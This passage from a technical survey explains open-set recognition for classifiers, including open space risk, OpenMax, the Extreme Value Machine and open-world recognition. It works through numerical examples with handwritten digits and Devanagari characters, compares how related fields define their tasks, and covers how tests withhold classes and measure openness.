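where $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets how much it counts. The trade-off is real for classifiers restricted to simple shapes, such as a half-line. A classifier that can take any shape can escape it by naming exactly the balls around the training samples. On the number line this means calling everything from 0 to 2 a 7, which gives no open space risk and gets all three training samples right.

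The method's behavior then depends on $r$. With $r$ at 0.01, it accepts only near copies of the training samples and rejects most new 7s, while with $r$ at 100 it accepts nearly everything. The formula doesn't specify $r$, so to choose it, a developer needs held-out samples of the known classes and an assumption about how close unknown inputs may come to those classes.

Because open space risk is measured by volume, it also rises with the number of features, even when the classifier's relative reach stays the same. The interval from −0.5 to 2.5 reaches 1.5 times as far from its centre as the space near the data, so a third of it is open. In ten dimensions, a ball with 1.5 times the radius has about 58 times the volume, so 98% of it is open. This score is as bad as the half-line's, although the ball is a far more cautious rule. Open space risk therefore does not estimate how often a classifier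 will accept unknown inputs. That depends on where the inputs fall, and Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that their formula has no term for this. They present it as only one possible definition.

### Limiting the territory of a class

Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-set machine adds a second flat boundary parallel to the one an SVM finds, and assigns the class only to inputs that fall between the two. In their illustration, an SVM trained to separate dogs from birds and frogs also labels a raccoon as a dog, because the dogs' side of its boundary extends without limit. A second boundary on the far side of the dogs can exclude the raccoon. The method then moves both boundaries to balance training error against open space risk.

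The 1-vs-set machine places a class between two parallel boundaries. With one feature, these enclose an interval, but with two features they enclose a strip that is endless in both directions. A strip 3 units wide running straight across a square 200 units wide covers an area of 600, while a single boundary that halves the square leaves 20,000 on each side. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) criticizes the machine because it reduces open space risk but still assigns a class to points in an infinite region.

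Curved boundaries can close the region, but they do not always do so. An SVM with a radial basis function kernel scores an input by its closeness to certain training samples:

$$f(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2} + b\right)$$

Each $y_i$ is 1 if the sample belongs to the class and −1 if it belongs to another, $\alpha_i$ is the sample's weight, $\gamma$ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance, and $b$ is a constant learned in training. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, prove that the region the classifier assigns to the class is bounded if and only if $b$ is negative. Far from all the samples, every exponential is close to zero, so $b$ alone determines the sign.

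Suppose the training set has one sample of the digit 7 at $x = 1$ and one of the digit 1 at $x = -1$, each with weight 1, and $\gamma$ is 1. The sum is about 0.98 at $x = 1$ and about 0.0000001 at $x = 5$. If $b$ is −0.1, the classifier accepts the first input as a 7 and rejects the second. If $b$ is 0.1, it accepts both, and it also classifies an input at $x = -100$ as a 7, although the nearest training sample is a 1. Mendes Júnior and colleagues note that ordinary training can make $b$ positive or negative, depending on the data. Their version of the SVM keeps $b$ negative for every class. They also find that the $P_I$-SVM can leave a class with an unbounded region, so its good results on digits did not depend on a guarantee that every region is bounded.

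### Compact abating probability

A more general solution uses scores that fall as an input moves away from the training data. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* introduced the name "compact abating probability" for such models. "Abating" means that the probability of belonging to a class decreases from known data towards open space. "Compact" means, roughly, that the region where the class remains possible is closed and limited in size.

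A simple abating score is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest training sample of the class. With a threshold of 0.2, the classifier rejects any input more than 1.61 away from every sample. Raising the threshold to 0.607 reduces this distance to 0.5, the radius $r$ in the example, so the classifier accepts no inputs in open space. Bendale and Boult prove that a suitable threshold also exists for weighted sums of such models, provided no weight is negative. They warn that the classifier may hardly generalise beyond its training samples when the threshold gives zero open space risk.

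They also show that a distance-based classifier can easily lose the property. The nearest class mean method stores the average feature vector of each class and picks the class whose average is closest. Researchers often turn its distances into probabilities with softmax. For an input far from every average, one class is usually still closer than the others by a wide margin, so its probability approaches 1, as happened at $x = 5$ in the first example.

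Bendale and Boult's Nearest Non-Outlier method uses the distance to each average directly. Apart from a constant factor, the score is

$$f_c(x) = 1 - \frac{\lVert x - \mu_c \rVert}{\tau}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of class $c$, measured after a learned linear transformation of the features. The score is 1 at the average, falls steadily and reaches zero at a distance of $\tau$. If no class has a positive score, the classifier returns "unknown". With 7s centred on 1 and $\tau = 2$, an input at 1.5 scores 0.75 and one at 5 scores −1.

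In the largest test, the method learned 500 ImageNet classes and was tested on those and 500 others. Bendale and Boult report an improvement of almost 74% over the nearest class mean method, but that baseline could not reject anything, so it got every unknown image wrong. In a smaller test with a fairer comparison, a threshold on the softmax probabilities did about as badly as no threshold, while the distance score did significantly better. The value of $\tau$ came from an experiment that treated some training classes as unknown, and changing it by 20% made little difference.

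A single $\tau$ suits classes that spread equally widely. The Extreme Value Machine of Rudd and colleagues instead gives each training sample its own reach. For a sample $x_i$, it finds the nearest samples of other classes and halves their distances, since a boundary midway between the two would lie there. It fits a Weibull distribution to the smallest of these half-distances, which gives the probability that a new input $x'$ is still on the sample's side:

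$$\Psi(x_i, x') = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\lVert x_i - x' \rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right)$$

The fitted numbers $\lambda_i$ and $\kappa_i$ control how far the reach extends and how abruptly it ends. With $\lambda_i = 1$ and $\kappa_i = 2$, the probability is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5, 0.37 at 1 and 0.02 at 2. The class's score is the highest probability from any of its samples. To save memory and time, the method drops samples whose reach largely duplicates that of others in the class.

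Rudd and colleagues justify the curve with extreme value theory. Under mild conditions, the smallest of many distances follows a Weibull distribution, however the distances as a whole are distributed. The theorem describes distances to samples of known classes. If the nearest 1s were 12 units from a 7 instead of 2, the 7's reach would extend to roughly 6 units and take in many more unknown inputs. A class with no close neighbours in training therefore gets a large region, even if it lacks them only because the developer left similar classes out. Artificial blends supply the missing neighbours, which probably explains why the Extreme Value Machine gained so much from them in the experiments of Koch and colleagues.

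### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax to give a trained neural network an "unknown" output without retraining it. OpenMax replaces softmax and works on the activation vector, the list of logits for all the classes. Bendale and Boult expected each class to have a typical pattern of logits. A photograph of a great white shark, for instance, also produces fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, and low ones for birds and baseballs. An image from an unknown class may have a high logit for "shark" without the rest of the pattern.

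The preparation has three steps:

1. For each class, collect the activation vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Average them to get the class's mean activation vector.
3. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.

The fitted curve gives the probability $F_c(d)$ that an image at distance $d$ is an outlier for class $c$. This probability is near 0 for typical distances and near 1 for distances greater than those of almost all the training images.

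For a new image, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top $\alpha$ of them. The class in rank $i$ keeps a fraction of its logit:

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F_i(d_i)$$

(The algorithm as printed has the exponential part of the Weibull formula in place of $F_i$, which would penalise typical images instead of outliers. The version here follows the paper's explanation.) The logit of each class is multiplied by its fraction, and the amounts removed add up to the logit of a new "unknown" class:

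$$\hat{v}_i = \omega_i v_i, \qquad \hat{v}_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_i (1 - \omega_i)\,v_i$$

The classifier then applies softmax to the revised logits to get the final scores. It rejects the image if "unknown" scores highest or if the highest score is below a threshold.

Suppose a network for the digits 0, 1 and 7 gives a Devanagari character the logits 9, 3 and 6. Softmax then gives the digit 0 a score of 0.95. A typical zero has the logits 9, 2 and 1, so the character's logit for 7 is unusually high. Let the outlier probability be 0.9 for the digit 0 and 1 for the digit 7, with $\alpha = 3$. The logit for 0 ranks first and is multiplied by $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}(0.9) = 0.4$. The logit for 7 ranks second and is multiplied by two thirds, while the logit for 1 ranks third and is unchanged.

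| | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Digit 7 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 9 | 3 | 6 | – |
| Softmax score | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.05 | – |
| Revised logit | 3.6 | 3 | 4 | 7.4 |
| OpenMax score | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

OpenMax rejects the character. A typical zero loses none of its logit and keeps a score above 0.99.

The calculation depends on the overall level of the logits, while softmax depends only on the differences between them. Subtracting 10 from every logit in this example, including those in the class averages, leaves the softmax scores, the ranks and all the distances unchanged. But the character's logits become −1, −7 and −4, and keeping 0.4 of −1 raises it to −0.4. The "unknown" logit comes to about −1.9, and OpenMax classifies the character as a 0 with a score of 0.76. The revision only works as intended if the leading logits are positive. Ordinary softmax training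 does not guarantee this, so a developer has to check.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a network that classifies images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test had 50,000 images of those classes, 15,000 images from 360 classes that the ImageNet contest organisers had dropped, and 15,000 "fooling" images. Other researchers had constructed the fooling images to score very high for some class that people don't see in them. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold (4.3 percentage points), and 9,847 more than the network with no threshold.

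These totals give only a rough idea of how well OpenMax handles unknown classes, because half of the images to be rejected were fooling images. In the paper's examples, OpenMax reduced the scores of two fooling images from 1.0 and 0.98 to zero. Two photographs from unseen classes started with softmax scores of only 0.15 and 0.25, which OpenMax changed to 0.17 and 0.10. The method was most useful when an image had both a high score and a strange pattern of logits, which may be less common in ordinary photographs than in fooling images.

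OpenMax also needs some unknown samples. Its network trains only on the classes it has to name, but Bendale and Boult chose the threshold, the number of distances and the value of $\alpha$ using a sample of images from other classes. They say that nobody can tune these settings for unknown unknown classes in general.

### When unknown inputs lie close to known classes

Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk when distance is measured between activation vectors. The proof does not establish where an unseen class will lie in that space. They concede that a different kind of shark, or another large fish, may produce a vector too close to a known shark's for OpenMax to reject the image. Such an image may still have low logits overall, so they keep the threshold on uncertainty alongside the distance test. OpenMax would also fail to reject an image of one kind of shark that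 had been altered to be classified as a similar kind.

*A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement of bounded open space risk from its definitions because almost any algorithm can now claim to meet it. Many modern networks scale their feature vectors to a fixed length, which puts every input on the surface of a sphere, and that surface is finite. The paper considers the overlap of classes in feature space at least as serious a problem as inputs that lie far away.

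A finite region can still be mostly open space. If feature vectors have two dimensions and length 1, all inputs lie on a circle with a circumference of 6.28. A flat boundary through the centre gives a class half of the circle, or 3.14. If the class's training samples cover an arc of 0.4, then 87% of its region is open space. Compact abating models are therefore still somewhat useful on a sphere, because they can confine the class to the area around its samples. Unknown inputs can also fall into gaps between the known classes. Many of the short feature vectors that the plain digit network produced for Devanagari characters lay between the classes, near the origin.

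An unknown class that overlaps a known one is harder to guard against. In the number-line example, 7s are centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the classifier accepts everything from −1 to 3, which includes about 95% of 7s. If an unknown class has the same spread and is centred on 7, the classifier accepts about 3 in 100,000 of its samples. If the unknown class is centred on 2, the classifier accepts 84%. Lowering the upper limit until the classifier accepts only 10% of the unknown class would leave it accepting just 37% of 7s. The developer would also have no reason to lower that limit, because without samples they can't tell which side of the 7s the unknown class is on.

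More training 7s would give a better description of the 7s but wouldn't remove the overlap. Other features might separate the two classes, but training on known classes does little to make the network learn them. For example, many Devanagari characters hang from a horizontal line, which a network trained only to tell ten digits apart can ignore wherever it doesn't help with that task. If the rest of the character looks like a digit, its feature vector may then be almost the same as that digit's, and no rule that works on feature vectors can tell them apart. Training the network to reject letters with long horizontal strokes could make it detect the line, but only if the developer thinks of the difference beforehand or happens to choose such letters.

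The same reasoning rules out any general guarantee. An unknown class could have all its samples inside the region that a classifier accepts as a 7, whatever that region is. The known training data would be identical whether or not that class existed, so no amount of it can reveal the problem. A guarantee therefore requires an assumption about the unknown classes, such as a minimum distance from every known sample in feature space. If all unknown samples lay at least 2 units away from the training 7s, then the score $e^{-d}$ with any threshold above 0.135 would reject them all. A developer can test such an assumption on classes left out of training, but cannot confirm it for classes that nobody has sampled.

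Experiments also give little evidence that a bound is the main source of good performance. Bendale and Boult applied the 1-vs-set machine, which was built around open space risk, to AlexNet's logits and got an F-measure of 0.407, against 0.595 for OpenMax. (The F-measure combines the share of accepted images that are correctly named with the share of known images that the classifier finds, and 1 is perfect.) In the ImageNet tests of Bisgin and colleagues, the plain network did much better on unseen classes with a threshold on the highest logit than with one on the highest softmax score, even though a logit threshold doesn't bound open space, because logits can grow without limit.

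*Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey from Boult's group, says that open-set algorithms provably bound the risk from unknown classes but that current techniques are still insufficient, especially for deep networks. The distance tests are still useful when unknown inputs are likely to look very different from the known classes, such as a company logo fed into a digit reader. When the likely unknowns resemble the known classes, such as an unlisted shark species or a script with digit-like shapes, a developer will usually gain more from collecting even a few samples of them to train on.

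## Which class types each task assumes

Several research fields study how to handle unfamiliar inputs, including anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection. These fields developed largely apart and use different words for similar problems. Their tasks are easier to compare by which class types each one assumes in training and in testing. The table combines a comparison by Geng and colleagues with the definitions of Yang and colleagues.

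| Task | Class types in training | Class types in testing | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set classification | Known known | Known known | A class name |
| Classification with rejection | Known known | Known known | A class name, or no answer when confidence is low |
| One-class classification and anomaly detection | Known known, treated as one "normal" class; sometimes a few known unknown samples | Known known, plus anomalies (flawed samples or other classes) | "Normal" or "anomalous" |
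| Novelty detection | Known known | Known known and unknown unknown | "Familiar" or "new" |
| Open-set recognition | Known known; in some versions also known unknown | Known known and unknown unknown | A class name or "unknown" |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Known known; often also known unknown | Known known and unknown unknown | A warning for unfamiliar inputs, and usually a class name for the rest |
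| Zero-shot learning | Known known, plus descriptions of unknown known classes | Unknown known; in the generalized version also known known | A class name |
| Few-shot learning | Known known, some with only a few samples | The classes with few samples; in the generalized version all classes | A class name |
| Open-world recognition | Known known, with more added over time | Known known and unknown unknown | A class name or "unknown", then an updated classifier |

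Anomaly detection has only one named class, "normal", even if the normal data cover many classes. The few-shot row differs from the scheme of Geng and colleagues, who count classes with only a few samples as unknown known.

### One pool of characters, many tasks

Suppose a developer has images of handwritten digits, letters and Devanagari characters, and chooses which to use for training and which for testing. In closed-set classification, the developer trains and tests on digits alone. Classification with rejection also uses only digits, but the classifier may decline to answer when a digit could be either a 1 or a 7.

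In anomaly detection, the developer must first define what is normal. If any handwritten digit is normal, the detector should pass all ten digits and flag everything else, but it does not have to identify the digit. Yang and colleagues compare this to a hot dog detector, for which French and American hot dogs are both normal, while steak, rice and real dogs are anomalies.

They also separate semantic anomaly detection, which looks for other classes, from sensory anomaly detection, which looks for flaws in samples of the right class. A factory camera that looks for scratched parts is doing sensory anomaly detection, as the digit reader would be if it flagged a smudged 7. The class types cannot describe this task, because a smudged 7 and a clean one both belong to a known known class.

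In novelty detection, the developer trains a system on digits, and it should flag Devanagari characters as new. Yang and colleagues consider this the same problem as semantic anomaly detection, with a difference mainly in attitude. People looking for anomalies usually expect errors or fraud, while people looking for novelties hope to learn from what they find.

Open-set recognition also requires the classifier to name each digit. Out-of-distribution detection is nearly the same task, since the classifier must flag the Devanagari characters without losing accuracy on the digits. In both tasks, the letters can be used in training as examples to reject or kept for testing as another unseen set.

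In zero-shot and few-shot learning, the developer gives the model information about the Devanagari characters, so they are no longer unknown unknown classes. A zero-shot model gets descriptions of them, such as "a loop below a horizontal bar", and a few-shot model gets perhaps five labelled images of each. In both tasks, the model has to name the characters.

Geng and colleagues also propose a "generalized" open-set recognition, in which the developer describes only the known classes. A classifier that has learned from digits what a closed loop looks like could identify one in an unknown character, which is more useful than only rejecting the character.

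### Four distinctions between the tasks

Yang and colleagues organise the tasks by which type of shift the system should detect, whether there are one or several known classes, whether the system has to name them, and whether all the data arrive at once.

On the first, sensory anomaly detection looks for covariate shift, while novelty detection, open-set recognition and most out-of-distribution detection look for semantic shift. Researchers broadly agree on what these terms mean in words but write them differently in symbols. Yang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in $P(Y)$, the distribution of labels. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define it as a change in the probability of each label given the input:

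$$P^{tr}(Y \mid X) \neq P^{te}(Y \mid X)$$

where $tr$ and $te$ stand for training and testing. This formula suits a letter O that looks exactly like a zero. In training, that shape always had the label 0, whereas in use it may be an O, so the same image now has different label probabilities. The formula suits most Devanagari characters less well. Training had no images like them, so it offers no label probabilities to compare.

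Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, begin with the same formula and add the condition that $P(X)$ stays the same. Taken literally, this excludes nearly every new class, since adding images of a new class normally changes $P(X)$. Later they use a better definition, which divides the attributes of an image into those that determine its class and those that can vary without changing it. In a handwritten digit, for example, the arrangement of the strokes determines the class, while the colour of the ink can vary. Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of the class-determining attributes, and covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the others.

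The number of known classes affects which methods work. Support vector data description, a common one-class method, encloses all the training data in the smallest possible sphere. Geng and colleagues report that merging several known classes into one for such a method worsens open-set recognition, because the method then doesn't use the differences between the classes. A sphere that holds both the 1s and the 7s, for example, may also contain the space between them, where an unknown character can fall. Geng and colleagues also report that fitting a separate one-class model to each known class detected new classes poorly.

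According to Yang and colleagues, open-set recognition differs from novelty detection with several known classes only in that it must also name the class of each known input. Developers may use class labels to train a novelty detector, but its output doesn't include them. A detector built on a network that classifies every 7 as a 1 can therefore still get a perfect score, provided it marks both digits as known. Yang and colleagues also place out-of-distribution detection among the tasks that require naming, except for density-based methods, which estimate how common similar inputs were in the training data and need not contain a classifier.

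Outlier detection differs from every task in the table because it has no training stage before testing. The detector receives all its data together, so the class types, which depend on what a training set contained, do not apply. For example, a developer with unsorted scans, mostly 7s with a few letters mixed in, might use outlier detection to find the odd ones so that the rest can serve as a clean training set. "Normal" means whatever most of the scans show, so if most were letters, the 7s would be the outliers.

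### Examples to reject in training

Researchers disagree most about where known unknown classes belong. Geng and colleagues allow a few labelled outliers in the training data for anomaly detection, but only known known classes for open-set recognition. By that standard, a digit classifier trained to reject letters is not doing open-set recognition, even if it later rejects Devanagari characters too. Yet their survey lists Dhamija and colleagues' work, which trained networks to reject letters, under open-set recognition. Yang and colleagues place the same work under out-of-distribution detection, alongside outlier exposure.

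Yang and colleagues exclude additional data from open-set recognition because, they argue, the field requires a theoretical bound on open space risk. But such a bound limits how much space a classifier assigns to its known classes, and a developer can impose one with a distance threshold whether or not the network has trained on additional data. Current practice is also broader than the strict definition. Günther, Koch and Bisgin, each with colleagues, trained on known unknown classes in studies they presented as open-set recognition.

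A better argument for the restriction is that it makes comparisons fair, since a reader trained on letters has an advantage over one that wasn't whenever the test characters resemble letters. But researchers can deal with this without banning letters by reporting separate results for classes absent from training, as Koch and colleagues did. The strict version of the task requires the set $\mathcal{B}$ of known unknown classes to be empty, while the broader version allows any $\mathcal{B}$ as long as the test includes classes from $\mathcal{A}$. Either version works if the paper states which one it uses.

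Opinions also differ on how to distinguish anomaly detection from novelty detection. Yang and colleagues mention a view that novelty detection should use no abnormal samples in training, whereas anomaly detection may use some.

### Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection

Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection as nearly the same problem, but list three differences. The two differ in their use of additional training data and in how researchers build their tests. Out-of-distribution detection is also broader, covering tasks such as labelling photographs that belong to several classes at once.

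In open-set recognition, researchers usually divide the classes of one dataset into known and unknown. *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of standard tests, trains models on six of the ten MNIST digits, tests them on all ten, and averages the results over five different divisions. In out-of-distribution detection, researchers usually train on a whole dataset and take the unknown inputs from other datasets. For example, a digit classifier would train on all ten digits and be tested on Devanagari characters or photographs.

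Unknown inputs from another dataset are usually easier to spot because they often differ in style as well as class. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in a network trained on four classes of CIFAR-10. Images of the other six classes produced much the same activity in the early layers as images of the four training classes, and differed only in later layers. Some images from other datasets, such as house numbers, already produced different activity in the early layers, which respond to textures and edges.

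The two traditions have become more similar. Tests of out-of-distribution detection now separate "near" datasets, whose classes resemble the known ones, from "far" datasets, whose content is very different (*Towards Open World Detection*, 2025). For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, for example, CIFAR-100 is a near dataset and a set of handwritten digits is a far one.

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, conclude that out-of-distribution detection has absorbed open-set recognition. They surveyed work with vision-language models, chiefly CLIP, a network that matches images to text. By June 2024 they had found thirteen papers in leading venues on out-of-distribution detection with such models and none on open-set recognition. Researchers still ran open-set recognition tests, in which they divided the ImageNet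 classes into known and unknown ones, but they called this "hard" out-of-distribution detection.

This is good evidence that the name was becoming less common in one area of research, but weaker evidence that the problems are identical. It is also not independent of the earlier survey, because Jingkang Yang worked on both. The older name still appears in more recent papers.

CLIP also changes the definition. A user types in a list of class names, and the network picks the one that best fits the image. Miyai and colleagues define an input as out-of-distribution if it belongs to none of the listed classes, regardless of what CLIP saw in its original training. This definition depends only on whether a class is on the list, so it does not distinguish known unknown classes from unknown unknown ones.

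*OpenHAIV* (Xiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes out-of-distribution detection as a yes-or-no decision and open-set recognition as a related task that also requires classifying the known samples accurately. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues, who require accurate classification in both tasks.

Wang and colleagues instead assign semantic shift to open-set recognition and covariate shift to out-of-distribution detection. In their example, a self-driving car needs open-set recognition to flag a bicycle as a new class and out-of-distribution detection to detect that night has fallen. The division is clear, but it does not match most out-of-distribution research. Even the six standard datasets that Wang and colleagues use to represent that field contain only classes absent from CIFAR-10, so they test for semantic shift too.

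### What happens when the fields exchange methods

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence in the same study. They ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test, and each field's training method also helped on the other field's tests. They measured the chance, in percent, that the system scores a randomly chosen known image as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one. With the highest logit as the score, an ordinary network averaged 94.4 on the out-of-distribution tests and 90.3 on the open-set tests. ARPL+CS, a training method from open-set recognition, raised these averages to 95.1 and 92.3. Outlier exposure, a training method from out-of-distribution detection, raised them to 98.6 and 93.6.

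Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between out-of-distribution and open-set test results, but there are exceptions. After outlier exposure, a scoring rule called SEM averaged 97.2 on the out-of-distribution tests and 32.6 on the open-set tests it completed. Chance is 50, so SEM usually scored the unseen classes as more familiar than the known ones. Testing it only against other datasets would not have revealed this.

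Outlier exposure also lost its advantage on larger photographs. Across several large tests with new classes, a network trained with scene photographs as outliers averaged about 81, compared with 84 for ordinary training. It did slightly better than ordinary training on new ImageNet classes but worse on new kinds of bird and car. Wang and colleagues attribute the method's earlier success largely to the similarity between the test images and the outliers used with small photographs. For large photographs, they found it hard to collect outliers that cover everything a classifier might encounter.

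More recent studies often borrow tests or scores from the neighbouring field. *TriScore* (2026), a paper on out-of-distribution detection, includes four open-set tests as a side check. Its method averaged 83.5 on the same measure, barely above an ordinary softmax score (83.4) and below a nearest-neighbour method (84.9). The check measured only how well each method separates known from unknown images, not whether it classifies the known images correctly, which open-set recognition also requires.

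*Open Horizons* applies four common out-of-distribution detection scores to CIFAR-10, split into six known and four unknown classes. The results ranged from 84 to 88 with features from CLIP, and from 48 to 65 with features from ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet. The source of the features mattered more than the choice of score. CLIP also led, 0.83 to 0.50, on a measure that combines naming the known classes with rejecting the unknown ones. The study used a single small dataset and trained only one layer on top of each network.

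The results support looking in both fields for methods to try, but not treating a good result in one field as evidence about the other.

Separating the fields by type of shift is also hard in practice, because both shifts can occur together. For example, a digit reader may receive Devanagari characters in the same week that a new scanner makes every digit paler. Xiang and colleagues tested this combination on satellite and aerial images of 94 known classes. With ordinary test images, a softmax threshold scored 88.4 at separating the known classes from similar new ones. When the known classes appeared in a kind of aerial image that was absent from training, the score fell to 54.4, so the detector was barely better than chance at telling new classes from known ones that looked different.

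Some systems adjust the network to new conditions while it is in use. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested four such methods on distorted photographs mixed with unknown classes. The methods struggled to classify known classes accurately while also rejecting unknown ones. They were also supposed to exclude unknown inputs from their updates, but some got through, so the networks were partly adapting to images they should have rejected.

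### Open-world recognition

In open-world recognition, letting new classes into the training data is the aim. Bendale and Boult defined the task in the paper that introduced their Nearest Non-Outlier method. Their definition has three parts: an open-set recogniser that can answer "unknown", a process for labelling the inputs it rejects, and a learning procedure that adds the labelled classes to the recogniser. With $\mathcal{C}_t$ for the set of classes the system can name at time $t$, each round gives

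$$\mathcal{C}_{t+1} = \mathcal{C}_t \cup \{\text{newly labelled classes}\}$$

In practice a round has four steps, because someone must also choose which rejected inputs are worth labelling. One example is a digit reader that is given the Devanagari character "ka" and uses the Nearest Non-Outlier method with two features and a maximum distance of 2.

1. **Detect.** An image of ka has the features (5, 4). The nearest digit average is that of the 3s, at (2, 3), which is 3.16 away. Every digit's score is therefore negative, and the reader answers "unknown".
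2. **Select.** The image joins the other rejected inputs, and a person picks out those that seem to show something new.
3. **Label.** The person finds twenty images of the same character and labels them "ka".
4. **Update.** The reader averages their features, which gives (5, 4.2), and stores this as an eleventh class.

The next image of ka has the features (5.3, 4), only 0.36 from the new average. Its score is 0.82, and the reader classifies it as ka. Ka is an unknown unknown class for the reader until the update and a known known class afterwards. Bendale and Boult call images "novel unknowns" after detection and "labelled unknowns" after labelling, but these are stages in handling data, not additional class types.

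The update can also create new mistakes. Suppose another Devanagari character, "kha", has the features (5.5, 5). Before the update, the reader rejected it because it was more than 4 away from the nearest digit average. It is only 0.94 from the average for ka, so the updated reader gives it a score of 0.53 and labels it "ka". Each new class adds a region where the reader can accept samples of other unknown classes.

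The cycle also depends on the accuracy of the first step. An image of ka that resembles a 3 closely enough to be accepted never reaches the person who could label it, and wrongly rejected digits add to the images that person must check. Suppose 10,000 characters arrive in a day, 100 of them Devanagari, and the reader rejects 90% of the Devanagari characters and 5% of the digits. The person then has 585 images to check, of which 495 are digits.

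Bendale and Boult wanted to avoid retraining the whole system for every new class, which at the time took five or six days for a network with 1,000 classes. Their method needs only the average of the new samples, which is very fast to calculate. However, they learned the transformation that produces the features from the initial classes alone, and it doesn't change when new classes are added. Starting with 200 classes gave better results than starting with 50. For the digit reader, this suggests that features learned from ten digits may be too few to tell many Devanagari characters apart.

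Their experiments did not run the whole cycle. At each stage they added new classes with perfect labels, regardless of what the system had rejected or accepted in testing. They argued that a human labeller would correct the system's mistakes, so errors would only create more work. They also warned that errors would compound if the system trained on its own test results.

Xiang and colleagues built a system of that riskier kind, with no human labels after the first round. It first learned 94 classes of satellite and aerial images from labelled examples, then received a mix of unlabelled images from known classes and 95 new ones. It had to detect the images from new classes, cluster them, and train on the clusters as new classes.

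Accuracy was 91.3% after the first round. Xiang and colleagues tried three ways of detecting new images and three ways of updating the network. After the second round, accuracy was 51.3% with the best combination and 28.9% with the worst. The best combination used the highest logit to detect new images and updated the network with iCaRL, which stores examples of old classes and trains on them again. The researchers blame the drop on errors in the new classes' training data. This is plausible because even the best combination had an accuracy of only 63.9% on unknown images at the detection step. The single figure for the second round does not show how much of the loss came from learning new classes badly and how much from forgetting old ones.

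In another experiment on the same image collection, the classifier began with 109 classes and then learned ten more at a time from a few labelled images of each. The method that did best with one image per new class finished at 59.6%, and it reached 66.6% with five. The starting classes and learning methods differed, so these figures are not strictly comparable with 51.3%, but they suggest that a few correct labels can help more than many automatically sorted images.

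Recent work still uses human labelling. In *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026), the detector sends unknown objects to an "oracle", which labels the new classes of interest. The model then learns these classes without retraining from scratch. Objects of no interest remain unlabelled, so the detector may send them again in every round. A developer could prevent this by training the detector to reject them, which would make their classes known unknown.

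## Testing on unknown classes

Researchers test a network on unknown unknown classes by keeping some of the classes they have out of training and using them only in the test. The score measures how the network handles those classes, and it is evidence about other classes only as far as they resemble the withheld ones. A reader also has to know which errors the researchers measured and whether the test classes influenced the design.

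### Withholding classes

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) describe the standard tests for small images. Three of them split MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house numbers into six known and four unknown classes each. Two tests that look harder, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, train the network on four CIFAR-10 classes and then test it with 10 or 50 classes from CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, supplies 20 known and 180 unknown classes. The unknown classes in every test come from a collection assembled for another purpose, so a network's success at rejecting unseen digits does not show that it would reject a coffee stain.

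*Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) applies the same idea to a program that identifies dwarf statues by finding the most similar reference photograph. The researchers test it on 1,691 photographs of known statues and 1,691 of unknown ones. To make a statue unknown, they remove every photograph of it from the reference set. The program doesn't need retraining after this because it only compares photographs, whereas a classifier with one output per class would need retraining each time.

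The number of withheld classes matters more than the number of images for predicting how often a classifier will accept samples of a new class. Suppose a digit reader is tested on four withheld classes, with 1,000 images of each, and accepts 0%, 1%, 2% and 57% of them respectively. The average of 15% is precise for these four classes because it is based on 4,000 images, but it is a poor forecast for a fifth class, whose acceptance rate might be close to any of the four.

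### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues introduced a number called openness to describe how much of a test consists of unknown classes. Geng and colleagues give the original formula as

$$O = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,|C_{TR}|}{|C_{TA}| + |C_{TE}|}}$$

where $|C_{TA}|$ is the number of classes to recognise, $|C_{TR}|$ the number used in training and $|C_{TE}|$ the number used in testing. An openness of 0 means a completely closed problem, and larger values mean a more open one.

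The formula fails when training includes classes that the network does not have to recognise. With 3 classes to recognise, 10 in training and 15 in testing, the fraction is 20/18 and its square root is about 1.05, so openness comes out at about −0.05. The problem would be more closed than a completely closed one, although the test has at least five classes that training lacked. Geng and colleagues therefore replace the number of classes to recognise with the number of training classes:

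$$O^* = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,|C_{TR}|}{|C_{TR}| + |C_{TE}|}}$$

The same case now gives $1 - \sqrt{20/25}$, or about 0.11. The two formulas agree when the network has to recognise all its training classes, as it does in most studies.

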